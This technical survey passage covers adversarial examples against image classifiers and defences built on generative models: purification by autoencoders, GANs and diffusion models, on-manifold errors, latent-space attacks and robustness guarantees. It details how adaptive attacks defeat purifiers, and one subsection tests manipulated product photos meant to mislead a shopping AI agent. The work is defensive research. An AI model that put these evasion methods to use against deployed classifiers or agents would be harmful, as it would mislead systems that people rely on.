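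The argument that purification is safe by a wide margin assumes that the model has learned the manifold exactly, that the mapping finds the nearest point, and that the classifier makes no mistakes on the manifold.

Purification also leaves the classifier unchanged, so it can protect a system that is already in use. The main alternative, adversarial training, trains the classifier on manipulated images. This takes much more computation and often works badly against kinds of manipulation not in the training set.

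### MagNet and later autoencoder defences

Meng and Chen's MagNet (2017) uses autoencoders trained only on unmanipulated images. It rejects an input if an autoencoder's reconstruction differs too much from it, or if the classifier's outputs for the two differ too much. It replaces the inputs it accepts with their reconstructions. Later the same year, Carlini and Wagner reported that MagNet gave little protection against attackers who took it into account.

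One weakness of such defences is that an encoder is itself a neural network, and small changes can mislead it as they mislead a classifier. Dou, Gao and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this in *AMRM-Pure* with a masked autoencoder, which hides some patches of an image and fills them in from the others. Imperceptible manipulations badly damaged the filled-in patches, because the network relied on distant, unrelated parts of the image instead of similar ones. Their own defence uses this sensitivity, adjusting the input to undo the disturbance before classification.

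In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested a modern version of MagNet's idea on ImageNet. They compressed each image with a learned encoder, rebuilt it with a decoder and classified the result. Some of their compression models can produce more or less realistic reconstructions. A realistic reconstruction of a tree has sharp but invented leaves, while a less realistic one is blurred there. The table gives the robust accuracy of a standard classifier, ResNet-50, against attackers who knew about the defence.

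| Compression model | Changes up to 4/255, less realistic | 4/255, more realistic | Changes up to 8/255, less realistic | 8/255, more realistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperprior and HiFiC | 1.0% | 11.8% | 0.02% | 6.7% |
| MRIC | 26.7% | 39.0% | 12.2% | 21.1% |
| CRDR | 16.3% | 34.5% | 8.6% | 21.2% |

More realistic reconstructions gave better protection in every comparison. This may be because they lie closer to the manifold, where the classifier is more reliable. Räber and colleagues suggest that the invented detail also hides what remains of the manipulation. But even with the best model, the classifier was wrong on almost four images in five at the larger limit. The attacks were also fairly short by default, so the true accuracy may be lower.

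### Defense-GAN and PixelDefend

Defense-GAN, which Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa published in 2018, replaces each input with the closest image that a GAN can produce. It searches for the latent code

$$z^* = \arg\min_z \lVert G(z) - x \rVert^2$$

and passes $G(z^*)$ to the classifier. The search starts from several random codes and keeps the best result. Unlike MagNet, it has no encoder to mislead, and the classifier only ever receives images from the generator's range. Even so, Jang and colleagues note that re-evaluations by 2018 had found defences of this type still vulnerable.

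Song, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *PixelDefend*, used a network that predicts each pixel from the ones before it, rather than a GAN or an autoencoder. This network gives every image a probability, and they found that adversarial examples mostly had low probability, whichever attack had produced them. Their defence goes through the image pixel by pixel, replacing each value with the most probable one within a small range around it. Against the strongest attack they tried, accuracy rose from 32% to 70% on CIFAR-10 and from 63% to 84% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures.

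Later tests were much less favourable. *NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026) lists PixelDefend's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 as 9% under attacks that account for the defence, compared with 95% accuracy on unmanipulated images.

### Rare images with a common nearest neighbour

A purifier can also damage genuine images. Suppose pixel space is a plane. Images of ordinary cats lie along a horizontal line at height 0, images of lorries lie along a parallel line at height 3, and images of hairless cats occupy a short stretch at height 2. The generative model has learned the two long lines but dropped the hairless cats. A photograph of a hairless cat is then 2 units from the nearest cat image the model can produce, but only 1 unit from the nearest lorry image. The purifier replaces the photograph with the lorry image, and the classifier labels it "lorry". Without the purifier, a classifier trained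 on even a few hairless cats might have labelled the photograph correctly.

If one photograph in a thousand shows a hairless cat, misclassifying those photographs lowers average accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points, so an ordinary test would hardly detect the problem. But an attacker who wants a cat labelled as a lorry can use an unaltered photograph of a hairless cat. The rule about half the distance between classes gives no protection, because it holds only if the model covers every kind of cat.

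Better optimisation would not reduce the error either, because the purifier in this example already finds the closest image in its range every time. The error comes entirely from images missing from that range.

### Bridges between classes and failed searches

A purifier can also output unrealistic images, because a continuous generator's range includes the bridges between kinds of image described in the previous section. If a manipulated image lies near a bridge, the closest generated image may be half cat and half lorry. A classifier trained on real photographs has had no examples of such images, so its label for one is unreliable.

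Jang and colleagues analyse this problem for noisy data. They consider the set of points where the probability density exceeds a threshold $\lambda$. Their first theorem concerns data from several separate manifolds, one per class, with random noise added. If the classes are far enough apart compared with the noise, there is a $\lambda$ for which this set contains all the manifolds but no connected piece of it contains more than one.

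In their second theorem, Jang and colleagues count the separate regions where the density is at least $\lambda$, both for the data and for a continuous generator. They conclude that the two counts differ if the generator's latent codes come from a mixture of fewer Gaussians than there are separate pieces in the data. The generator then produces some points where its own density is at least $\lambda$ but the density of real data is below $\lambda$, and a purifier can return one of these points.

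The second theorem is too strong as stated because it covers every continuous generator. As described in the previous section, a steep enough generator can turn a single bell curve into exactly two bell-shaped clusters, and its islands then match those of the data. The theorem needs a limit on how sharply the generator can stretch its latent space. Trained networks have limited slopes, and Jang and colleagues' experiments produced the bridges they expected.

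They used three two-dimensional datasets: two interlocking half-moons, three spiral arms and two concentric circles. For each dataset, they trained two invertible generators. The first was trained on all the classes together and started from one fewer Gaussian than there were classes. The second had a Gaussian for each class and was trained on each class separately. The first generator connected separate curves with regions of high probability density, while the second generally kept the curves apart.

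To test purification, Jang and colleagues moved points 0.2 units off their curves, searched for the output of each generator closest to the moved point, and measured its distance from the original point.

| Dataset | Distance before purification | After, classes learned together | After, classes learned separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-moons | 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| Spirals | 0.2 | 1.52 | 0.44 |
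| Circles | 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.18 |

When the classes were learned together, purification left points three to eight times further from their originals than the manipulation had. Learning the classes separately cut the error by 70% or more, but on the spirals purification still left points further from their originals than the manipulation had.

Some of these failures came from the search, not the range. A search that starts on the wrong half-moon moves along it to the point nearest the input and stops, because every small step from there increases the distance. In another case, the search ended at a point on neither half-moon.

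The results in the table do not separate the two causes, because the searches with separately learned classes also started once on each curve. In a further experiment, Jang and colleagues gave both generators the same number of starting points and put them in front of a deliberately badly trained classifier. Maps of the resulting decisions still looked closer to the ideal when the classes had been learned separately, so the shape of the generator's range matters too. But the researchers compared the maps only by eye, and all the data were curves in a plane. Nobody knows how many separate pieces a generator of photographs should have.

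### Mistakes on the manifold

Even a perfect mapping leaves an image unchanged if it is already on the manifold, so purification cannot correct the label when the classifier mislabels a realistic image in the generator's range. Researchers disagree about how many adversarial examples are of this kind. A generator that covers more of the manifold does not help with these examples, and may even leave more of them unchanged.

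### Diffusion models as purifiers

Diffusion models miss fewer kinds of image than GANs and generate fewer images that fall in gaps in the manifold, which suggests they might be better at purifying manipulated images. The best-known method, DiffPure, introduced by Nie and colleagues in 2022, adds random noise to the input and then removes it with a diffusion model. The noise masks the manipulation, and denoising recovers a realistic image without a search for a latent code.

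Adding too little noise leaves some of the manipulation in place, but adding too much may change what the denoised image shows. Nguyen and colleagues illustrate this with data in two clusters, at −1 and 1 on a line. Noise can move a genuine point from the cluster at 1 so far left that denoising takes it to the cluster at −1.

This risk is much greater for rare images. Suppose the two clusters are very narrow, the diffusion model is perfect, and its denoising steps add no new randomness. Denoising then keeps the points in order, so if 1% of the data are in the cluster at 1, the rightmost 1% of the noisy points end up there. The table gives the share of genuine points from the cluster at 1 that denoising moves to the wrong cluster.

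| Share of the data at 1 | Noise with standard deviation 0.5 | Noise with standard deviation 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 16% |
| 1% | 15% | 68% |

The diffusion model in this example covers the rare cluster perfectly, but a noisy point near 1 can still be more likely to have come from the common cluster, because that cluster is 99 times as large. Good coverage is therefore not enough to protect rare images. Average accuracy would again barely reflect the problem, since only 1.4% of all points change cluster at the higher noise level.

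### Why early tests were too favourable

An undefended CIFAR-10 classifier has a robust accuracy of about 0% against changes of up to 8/255. DiffPure's robust accuracy was 70.64% in its original test. Later tests of DiffPure and closely related methods, with the same limit, gave much lower figures. The table includes results from Liu and Wei and from Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*.

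| Test | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original DiffPure test, 2022 | 70.64% |
| Re-test with more accurate gradients, 2023 | 46.84% |
| Du and colleagues, exact gradients | 42.75% |
| Liu and Wei, fixed randomness | 23.7% |
| Another test with controlled randomness | 16.8% |

One reason for the early overestimates is the length of the computation. To find misleading changes, testers use gradients, which measure how each pixel affects the classifier's output. When a diffusion purifier precedes the classifier, an exact gradient must account for every denoising step, of which there can be hundreds. A straightforward calculation stores all the intermediate results, which takes too much memory. Many testers therefore used approximate gradients, which weakened their attacks.

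Du and colleagues found a way to compute exact gradients with much less memory. They compared an attack using these gradients with an earlier one, DiffAttack, and counted successes in the same way for both. On a DiffPure-style defence, robust accuracy fell from 61.57% under DiffAttack to 42.75% under the exact-gradient attack. On a second diffusion purifier, it fell from 67.65% to 35.29%. The defences were the same under both attacks, so much of their apparent strength came from the difficulty of testing them.

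The other reason is that diffusion purification adds new noise every time, so a change that misleads the classifier on one run may fail on the next. Liu and Wei found that the most misleading changes for two different sets of random numbers had an average correlation of only 0.08. The standard remedy is to average the gradient over many runs, but the resulting changes had a correlation of only 0.17 with the most misleading change for the run being evaluated.

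To remove this effect, Liu and Wei used the same random numbers to search for a misleading change and to test it. Robust accuracy fell from 71.9% to 23.7% on CIFAR-10, and from 63.7% to 29.5% on ImageNet with changes of up to 4/255. About two thirds of the apparent robustness on CIFAR-10 therefore came from unpredictability.

Whether a test should fix the randomness is debatable. A real system can keep its random numbers secret, so 23.7% may be too pessimistic when an attacker has only one try. But randomness protects less when the attacker can try again. If a manipulated image gets the wrong label in 30% of runs, the chance of at least one wrong label in ten runs is 97%. Protection that comes from randomness is also not evidence that the model has learned the manifold.

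Careless handling of randomness can also make attacks look stronger than they are. If testers count a success as soon as one random run gives the wrong label, they may count changes that usually fail. Du and colleagues avoid this by averaging the classifier's outputs over 50 purified copies of each image. Compared with using a single copy, this raised accuracy on unmanipulated images from 89.00% to 93.33%, but lowered robust accuracy from 45.69% to 42.75%.

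### How diffusion purification protects a classifier

In Liu and Wei's CIFAR-10 tests, purification increased the average distance between manipulated images and their originals from 1.08 to 3.64 units. The purifier replaces fine detail with other plausible detail, so the protection that remains does not come from restoring the original image. The purifier's random noise affected the output about 170 times as much as small differences between inputs did.

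When the noise is fixed, however, purification pulls similar inputs closer together, which also shrinks the manipulation. Images that were 1.00 units from their common centre ended up 0.24 units from the centre of the purified images. If a change of 8/255 shrinks to 0.23 of its size, it affects the classifier roughly as much as a change of 1.8/255 would without a purifier, and the classifier still labels many images correctly after a change that small. Liu and Wei used the amount of shrinking and the classifier's own sensitivity to predict a robust accuracy of 26.0%, close to the measured 23.7%.

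More noise increases the shrinking. Robust accuracy rose from 0.1% after 10 noise steps to 8.6% after 50 and 35.3% after 150. But more noise also changes unmanipulated images more, which eventually lowers accuracy on them.

Liu and Wei's analysis also suggests that purification mainly shrinks changes that move an image off the manifold and leaves changes along it mostly intact. The ideal denoiser for the long, thin streak of data in an earlier section did the same.

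This may explain the worst result for diffusion purification so far. In *TARO*, Wesego and Rooshenas (2026) tested two standard diffusion purifiers on CIFAR-10 against smooth changes that stay closer to the statistics of natural images, and both had a robust accuracy of 0%. This figure is not directly comparable with those in the table, because the test used only 64 images, repeated three times, and limited changes by their visual effect instead of by a maximum per pixel. Still, it shows that good results against one type of change may not carry over to another.

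### Purifiers from 2026

Nguyen and colleagues' purifier, NADD, uses much more noise than DiffPure. To keep the picture recognisable, it steers the denoising towards images at a moderate distance from the input, because images that are too close may still contain the manipulation and images that are too far may show something else. NADD takes about one second per ImageNet image, compared with 47 seconds for the previous best method, and uses few enough denoising steps that exact gradients can be computed.

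On CIFAR-10, NADD's robust accuracy was 59.52%, below the 66% of the best adversarially trained classifier of the same design in the comparison. On ImageNet it reached 44.23% with changes of up to 4/255, against 39.11% for the best adversarially trained classifier. Its accuracy on unmanipulated ImageNet images was 76.23%.

The ImageNet result may be too high. It comes from AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value, AutoAttack gave lower figures than the other main test for every adversarially trained classifier but higher figures for every purifier, including 71.09% for NADD. This suggests that purifiers' randomness makes AutoAttack less effective. However, AutoAttack gave NADD the lower figure when the limit applied to the total length of the change instead.

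Wesego and Rooshenas's purifier, TARO, denoises an image at several noise levels and adjusts the image step by step towards a combination of the results. Higher noise removes more of the manipulation but preserves less detail. In the main test on CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255, TARO's best robust accuracy was 88.57%, but that test used approximate gradients.

A two-level version's score fell from 88.27% to 71.09% in a stricter test that followed the whole purification. A variant with an added model of typical manipulations scored 87.50% in the stricter test and 90.1% against the smooth changes. But this variant learns from examples of manipulations, so it may do worse against unfamiliar ones. The stricter test used only 128 images, so its margin of error is about 6 to 8 percentage points. These results are promising, but the record of earlier purifiers is a good reason to wait for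 tests by other researchers.

### Purifiers for AI agents

An AI agent that shops online may encounter a manipulated product photograph. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, tested diffusion purifiers that process images before such an agent sees them. The attackers knew which model the agent used but did not know about the purifier. They could change the photograph of one wrong product by up to 64/255 per pixel value, enough to be visible.

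On 60 shop pages, an agent with a fast diffusion purifier chose the right product 85.0% of the time. Simple treatments, such as JPEG compression or added noise, reached at most 40.0% when they did no more harm to unmanipulated pages than the purifier did. Very strong JPEG compression reached 68.3%, but it lowered accuracy on unmanipulated pages by 7.5 percentage points, compared with 3.0 for the purifier. Some purifiers try to estimate a manipulation's location or strength, but these estimates gave no more protection than a fixed amount of noise.

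Lin and colleagues also used questions about text in photographs to measure how much purification harms genuine images. Many diffusion purifiers first shrink the image to the size their model was trained on, here 256 × 256 pixels. This alone can make small writing illegible, and the agent's accuracy fell by 35.7 percentage points. When the purifier worked on overlapping tiles at full resolution and the agent took a majority vote over 20 purified copies, accuracy fell by only 4.0 points.

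The 85.0% figure does not apply to attackers who know about the purifier, and that knowledge can make a large difference. Lin and colleagues cite an earlier study of agents in which JPEG compression cut the attack success rate from 93.3% to 21.6%. The rate rose to 53.3% when attackers took the compression into account.

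## Errors on the manifold and tests confined to what a generator can produce

Purification is designed for manipulations that move an image off the manifold. According to the off-manifold account, nearly all adversarial examples are produced this way, because a classifier learns from images on the manifold and its output elsewhere is arbitrary. Classifiers also misclassify some realistic images, according to the on-manifold account. Both accounts have good evidence, largely because researchers have searched for adversarial examples in different ways.

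### Evidence for the off-manifold account

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, trace adversarial examples to codimension, the number of dimensions of pixel space minus that of the manifold. Training images constrain a classifier along the manifold, but not in the many directions that lead away from it. Suppose every cat image lies at (−1, 0) in a plane and every lorry image at (1, 0). A classifier that outputs "lorry" whenever $x + 100y > 0$ classifies all these images correctly, but raising a cat's second coordinate by just over 0.01 changes its label.

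The density model that Song and colleagues trained for PixelDefend gave adversarial examples low probabilities, as this account predicts. But random noise of the same size also made images less probable, without reducing the classifier's accuracy as much, so low probability is not enough to cause an error. It isn't necessary either. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) describes an attack designed to produce both a wrong label and a high probability. The resulting images were more probable under the model than the originals.

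Local dimension provides weaker evidence. *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2018) measured it in a classifier's hidden layers and argued that adversarial examples lie in unusual regions, close to the data but off their manifold. However, *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Lu, Chen and Yu, 2018) found the measure ineffective for adversarial examples made with a different network. There is no reason to expect those examples to lie closer to the image manifold, so the measure may depend more on how an attack affects one particular network than on distance from the manifold. *GeoDetect* (2026) reports a similar pattern in CLIP, which represents images and text in a shared space. Adversarial changes shifted its image representations along directions where ordinary images' representations hardly vary.

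*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2018) provides the most direct evidence, using a dataset built to have a known manifold. The dataset consists of the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated. For each adversarial example, Stutz et al. searched for the closest image that this process could produce with the same letter and font. The closest image was almost always the original, so the attack had left the manifold at nearly a right angle. A random change would do the same, because almost every direction is nearly perpendicular to a manifold with so few dimensions. The result shows that ordinary attacks find errors off the manifold, but there could be others on it.

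In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) measured how many directions in pixel space the images that a classifier confidently assigns to one class vary in. They started from random noise and adjusted it until a CIFAR-10 classifier was more than 90% confident that it showed, say, a cat. The resulting images still looked like noise and varied substantially in about 3,060 of the 3,072 directions, compared with about 10 for real images of a class. If the images classified as cats fill nearly all of pixel space, every picture of a lorry is close to one of them. Across 18 networks, those whose images varied in fewer directions had higher robust accuracy, but even for the most robust networks the images varied in about 250.

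These figures are not intrinsic dimensions. For any continuous classifier, the set of images confidently classified as cats has the full 3,072 dimensions, because an image classified with 95% confidence stays above 90% after any small enough change. The correlation with robustness is also partly expected, because a robust network requires larger changes to turn noise into a "cat", which leaves less of the original noise.

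### The concentric-spheres experiment

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, looked for errors on a manifold they knew exactly. Their data lie on two concentric spheres in 500-dimensional space, with radii 1 and 1.3. The classifier must decide which sphere a point is on. Measuring the point's distance from the centre would solve the task perfectly.

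"Adversarial Spheres" describes a network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units, trained on 50 million random points to tell two concentric spheres apart. The network made no errors on 10 million new random points from each sphere. A search that followed the classifier's gradient, rescaling the point after every step to keep it on its sphere, did find errors. On the inner sphere, these were an average distance of 0.18 from random points, while the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. The errors are on the data manifold, and because every point on a sphere is equally probable, they are not in a low-density region.

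Gilmer and colleagues prove that any classifier with a small error rate has this problem. If it mislabels a fraction $\mu$ of the inner sphere in $n$ dimensions, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The errors are as far away as possible when they form a single round cap at one pole. On an ordinary sphere in three dimensions, a cap with 1% of the area is small, and a point on the equator is 1.27 away from it. In 500 dimensions nearly all of the sphere's area is close to the equator, so a cap with 1% of the area has to extend to within 0.10 of it.

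At an error rate of 1 in 10 million, the limit is only about 0.23. Increasing the distance from 0.10 to 0.21 requires reducing the error rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 600,000. Three network designs, trained on datasets of different sizes, all came close to the limit whenever their error rates were high enough to measure.

A simpler network shows how such errors arise. Its decision boundary is an ellipsoid, $\sum_i \alpha_i x_i^2 = 1$, and it makes no errors if all 500 coefficients $\alpha_i$ are between 0.59 and 1. After training on a million points, its estimated error rate was below 1 in 10 billion, yet more than half of its coefficients were outside this range. At a random point, the errors in the coefficients average out, but an attacker can move the point towards the coordinates with the worst coefficients. With unlimited training data, the same network learned a perfect boundary.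 When Gilmer and colleagues started it from a perfect boundary, further training reduced the average loss, but adversarial examples appeared after 1,000 steps.

The spheres are a counterexample to the claim that adversarial examples must lie off the manifold, but they are a poor model of photographs. For MNIST digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that contains 1% of the images and lies 6.59 units from the average digit. An ordinary network with a 0.7% error rate had errors only 1.3 units away. Digits vary much more in some directions than others, so errors can be both rare and distant. Real classifiers are far from that limit. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise treats the result as a warning about geometry that probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

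Even on the spheres, the difficulty depends on the learning method. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a nearly perfect robust classifier trained on a modest number of points. The classifier uses the distance between points, which is almost always about 1.41 for two random points on the inner sphere and about 1.84 for two on the outer sphere.

### Detecting errors on the manifold

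Gilmer and colleagues conclude that errors on the spheres have no special feature that a defence could use to recognise them. Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, reply that a model might still detect an error that lies on the true manifold. Suppose a classifier learns a density for each class and chooses the class with the highest density for the image. If it makes an error because its density for the correct class is too low, and the other densities are low too, it can reject the image as improbable.

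They also prove that this cannot be guaranteed, even for a nearly perfect model. In a version of their example with 3,072 dimensions, nearly all of class A lies in a thin shell between radius 1 and radius 1.05, but one image in 10,000 lies within radius 1. Class B is mostly far away, but one in a million of its images also lies within radius 1. The model reproduces class B's distribution exactly but spreads class A evenly over the whole ball of radius 1.05. The region within radius 1 has only about 10^-65 of that ball's volume, so the model in effect drops the rare images of class A.

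This mistake raises KL(data‖model) by only about 0.007, but the model now labels everything inside the shell as B, although class A images are 100 times as common there. An attacker can move almost any class A image inwards by at most 0.05, and the model will then mislabel it and give it a slightly higher probability than before. If a generative model represents a rare region poorly, common images can therefore become vulnerable too.

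Fetaya and colleagues attacked generative classifiers with a method that starts from an image of another class and moves towards the target image. When the attack also had to avoid detection, it never succeeded on MNIST but always succeeded on CIFAR-10. The models gave blends of two MNIST digits a low probability, which blocked the attacker's path, but they gave blends of two CIFAR-10 photographs a higher probability than real photographs. A later density model by Guth and colleagues gave most blends a lower probability, so this failure may come from the models Fetaya and colleagues used.

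### Attacks on pixels and on latent codes

Stutz and colleagues also looked for on-manifold errors in images of handwriting, clothing and faces. They trained a separate generator for each class and changed an image's latent code instead of its pixels. These errors were harder to find than ordinary adversarial examples, but they existed in every dataset. The changes were meaningful ones, such as removing the tail of an 8 or the collar of a pullover.

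They argue that these are simply generalisation errors, because such images could have appeared in an ordinary test set. Training on them improved accuracy on ordinary test images. However, a large enough change to the latent code can change the image's true class. Using a separate generator for each class reduces this risk, but some of the letters that the learned generators produced were misshapen.

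In *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022) explain why training against pixel attacks does little to prevent on-manifold errors. They model each class as a bell curve that is wide along the manifold and has no width in other directions. Moving a point a distance $s$ from the centre in a direction with variance $\lambda$ increases the loss by $s^2/2\lambda$. In the earlier example of a long, thin streak, the variances are 1 along the streak and 0.0001 across it, so a shift of 0.1 increases the loss by 0.005 along the streak and by 50 across it. An attacker limited only by distance will therefore move across the streak. Training on the resulting examples improves the classifier in that direction but neglects errors along the manifold.

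Their experiments agree with this prediction. The table gives accuracy under two attacks, one that changes pixels within a small limit and one that changes a generator's latent code.

| Training | CIFAR-10, pixel attack | CIFAR-10, latent attack | ImageNet, pixel attack | ImageNet, latent attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.4% | 3.4% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Against pixel attacks | 50.2% | 8.5% | 38.9% | 7.2% |
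| Against latent attacks | 3.2% | 26.7% | 0.0% | 27.5% |
| Against both | 49.8% | 28.5% | 37.9% | 20.5% |

Xiao and colleagues consider the latent attacks stronger, but the comparison is uneven because a small change to a latent code can greatly change many pixels. In a fairer test, with the same size limit on both attacks, changes along the 500 directions in which CIFAR-10 images vary most lowered accuracy to 12%, while changes along the 500 in which they vary least lowered it to 22%. However, a straight direction in which images vary a lot can still lead off a curved manifold.

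The two accounts are compatible. An attacker limited only by the size of the change will usually produce an image off the manifold. But any classifier that still misclassifies new photographs also has errors on the manifold, and training against pixel attacks leaves many of these errors uncorrected.

### Searching a generator for failures

The latent attack can also be used to test a classifier. A tester adjusts a few hundred latent numbers, rather than 150,528 pixel values, until the classifier mislabels the generated image. The result is often a picture that a camera could have taken, so the test reveals mistakes the classifier could make on unmanipulated images.

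*NatADiff* (2025) runs such a search with a diffusion model, steering it towards images of one class that a classifier assigns to another. For 12 pairs of ImageNet classes, the resulting images formed clusters between the two classes in a feature space. That region contains both realistic borderline cases and the unrealistic mixtures described earlier, so someone has to check that each failure is a believable photograph with a clear correct label.

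A latent search can only find images that the generator can produce. *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026) relaxes this limit by adding the difference between two generated images to a real photograph, so the search can start from a photograph that the generator cannot produce. The possible changes still cover only a tiny part of pixel space, because a generator with *k* latent numbers allows at most 2*k* dimensions of change, or 256 when *k* is 128.

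### Training on generated failures

Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *The Robust Manifold Defense*, search for pairs of latent codes instead of single ones. They look for two codes $z$ and $z'$ whose images are close together but get very different outputs from the classifier $C$:

$$\max_{z,z'} \mathcal{L}\big(C(G(z)), C(G(z'))\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert G(z) - G(z')\rVert \le r.$$

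Neither image has to resemble a training image, so the search can find weaknesses that attacks on training images miss. A related search, limited to small changes to real digits, reduced Defense-GAN's accuracy to 3%, compared with 55% under an earlier attack.

To train a robust MNIST classifier, they started with one already trained against pixel attacks. They then trained it for one step on 50 pairs from the latent search, followed by five more passes of ordinary adversarial training, and repeated this cycle about ten times. Against changes with a total length of up to 1.5, the classifier correctly labelled 96.26% of real test digits, compared with 91.88% for the best earlier method.

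When the limit rose from 1.5 to 2.5, the classifier's accuracy fell by only about one percentage point, while two competing methods lost 14 and 22 points. Such a small drop could mean that the classifier is very robust or that the attack became worse at finding its errors. The improvement came from only about 500 generated pairs. Jalal and colleagues suggest that these pairs push the classifier out of a poor solution, after which ordinary adversarial training finds a better one. Using too many pairs made the classifier fit flaws in the generated images.

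Other researchers use generators to train for different kinds of robustness. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) uses them to model natural variation in images instead of small manipulations. *Breaking Latent Prior Bias in Detectors for Generalizable AIGC Image Detection* (2025) trains detectors of AI-generated images on pictures generated from starting noise that was adjusted to fool them. This helped the detectors generalise considerably more than training on pixel attacks did.

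### Images that the generator leaves out

Suppose a generator covers 95% of the probability of real images, to within some small tolerance, and a classifier makes no errors on anything the generator produces. If the classifier mislabels a fraction $u$ of the other 5%, its average error rate on real images is

$$0.95 \times 0 + 0.05 \times u.$$

The clean result puts no limit on $u$, the error rate on the missing 5%, so the average error rate can be anything from 0% to 5%. But an opponent can draw every input from that 5%, and the error rate is then $u$, which can be as high as 100%. If $u$ is one half, the classifier gets 97.5% of ordinary photographs right but only half of the opponent's.

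Testing more latent codes does not cover the missing images, because every code produces an image within the generator's range. Generators tend to omit rare kinds of image, and the classifier has probably trained on few examples of them, so $u$ may well be higher than the error rate on common images.

The test must therefore include real photographs. A random sample of 1,000 would include about 50 from the missing 5%, and if half of those were mislabelled, the test would reveal about 25 errors. But a sample that small will probably contain none of the rarest kinds of image, so testers have to collect those deliberately.

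Some privacy attacks reconstruct a classifier's training images by searching the images a GAN can generate, as in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (Smith, Torp and Breuer, 2026). These attacks are limited in the same way, by how much the images the GAN can generate overlap with the private data.

### Guarantees for generated and real images

A proof that a classifier is robust on every image a generator can produce does not show that it is robust on real images. Jalal and colleagues argue that the guarantee extends to real images if the generator can produce images close enough to them. Their argument works for a defence that replaces each input with the nearest generated image before classifying it.

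Suppose a real image is within a distance $\eta$ of the range, and an attacker moves it by at most $\epsilon$. The original image's replacement is within $\eta$ of the original, so it is within $\eta + \epsilon$ of the manipulated image. The manipulated image's own replacement is at least as close to the manipulated image, so the two replacements are at most $2\eta + 2\epsilon$ apart. If the classifier gives the same label to every pair of generated images this close together, the attack fails.

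This condition soon becomes impossible to meet. With $\eta = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.5$, the classifier has to give the same label to all generated images up to 3 units apart. In an earlier example, that was the distance between a cat image and the nearest lorry image. If the generator has dropped hairless cats, $\eta$ has to be larger still to include them.

The argument also fails for a classifier that receives the image itself, such as the cat and lorry classifier from the start of this section. If the generator produces only points with $y = 0$, a cat has to move a full unit within the generator's range before its label changes, but a shift of just over 0.01 is enough if it can move anywhere in the plane.

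*Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (Niazi, Anani and colleagues, 2026) provides guarantees around real images, but only for some kinds of change. It builds on randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes the most common label. If a share $p$ of all possible noisy copies gets that label, no change smaller than $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ can alter the result, where $\sigma$ is the noise level. The paper's version finds the image's 500 nearest neighbours in the training data and adds noise only in the directions in which those neighbours vary, with more noise where they vary more.

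At the highest noise level, the new smoothing method guaranteed correct answers from a smile detector on 86% of 100 test photographs of faces. Ordinary smoothing did so on 45%, because the detector always answered "no smile". However, the same noise level means different amounts of noise in the two methods, since the new method scales the noise to the differences between neighbours. Its guarantee covers at most 500 directions around each photograph, and an attacker can use any of the others.

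The guarantee also depends on which images are in the training data. Niazi and colleagues left out all faces with a certain attribute, then tested the detector on faces that had it. Leaving out eyeglasses caused one of the largest drops in the share of guaranteed correct answers. Neighbours without glasses do not show how glasses change a face, so the guarantee cannot be expected to cover a change that adds them.

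## Flagging unfamiliar images by probability or reconstruction error

If a smile detector has never been trained on faces with glasses, rejecting such a face may be safer than guessing. Rejection also makes gaps in a generative model less harmful. If the model does not cover hairless cats, purifying a photograph of one may turn the cat into a lorry, whereas flagging the photograph would send it to a person.

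Generative models offer two alarms of this kind. One rejects an image $x$ if its density under the model is too low, and the other rejects it if an autoencoder reconstructs it badly:

$$\log p(x) < a \qquad \text{or} \qquad \lVert x - g(f(x))\rVert^2 > b.$$

An engineer chooses the thresholds $a$ and $b$ using ordinary images, for example so that 5% of those images are flagged as unfamiliar.

Low probability and high reconstruction error both identify an unfamiliar image when it is very different from the ordinary ones and no simpler than they are. *An Introduction to Autoencoders* (2022) describes an autoencoder trained on 60,000 handwritten digits and tested on 10,000 new digits and one picture of a shoe. The shoe had the largest reconstruction error.

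### Alarms based on GANs

A GAN provides neither alarm directly. It has no encoder, and it gives zero probability to everything outside its range.

Krusinga, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the (un)interpretability of natural image distributions using generative models*, compute a density for the images a GAN generates. If $J$ is the matrix of slopes of the generator $G$ at a latent code $z$, the density of $G(z)$ within the range is

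$$p(G(z)) = p(z)\,\det(J^{\mathsf{T}}J)^{-1/2}.$$

The determinant term corrects for how the generator stretches latent space. If the generator takes two latent numbers and stretches distances by 2 in one direction and by 3 in a perpendicular one, a small patch of latent space grows to six times its area, so the probability density there falls to a sixth.

Krusinga and colleagues trained a second network to predict this density for any image from its pixels alone. They trained it only on generated images, so its output for a real photograph is an extrapolation.

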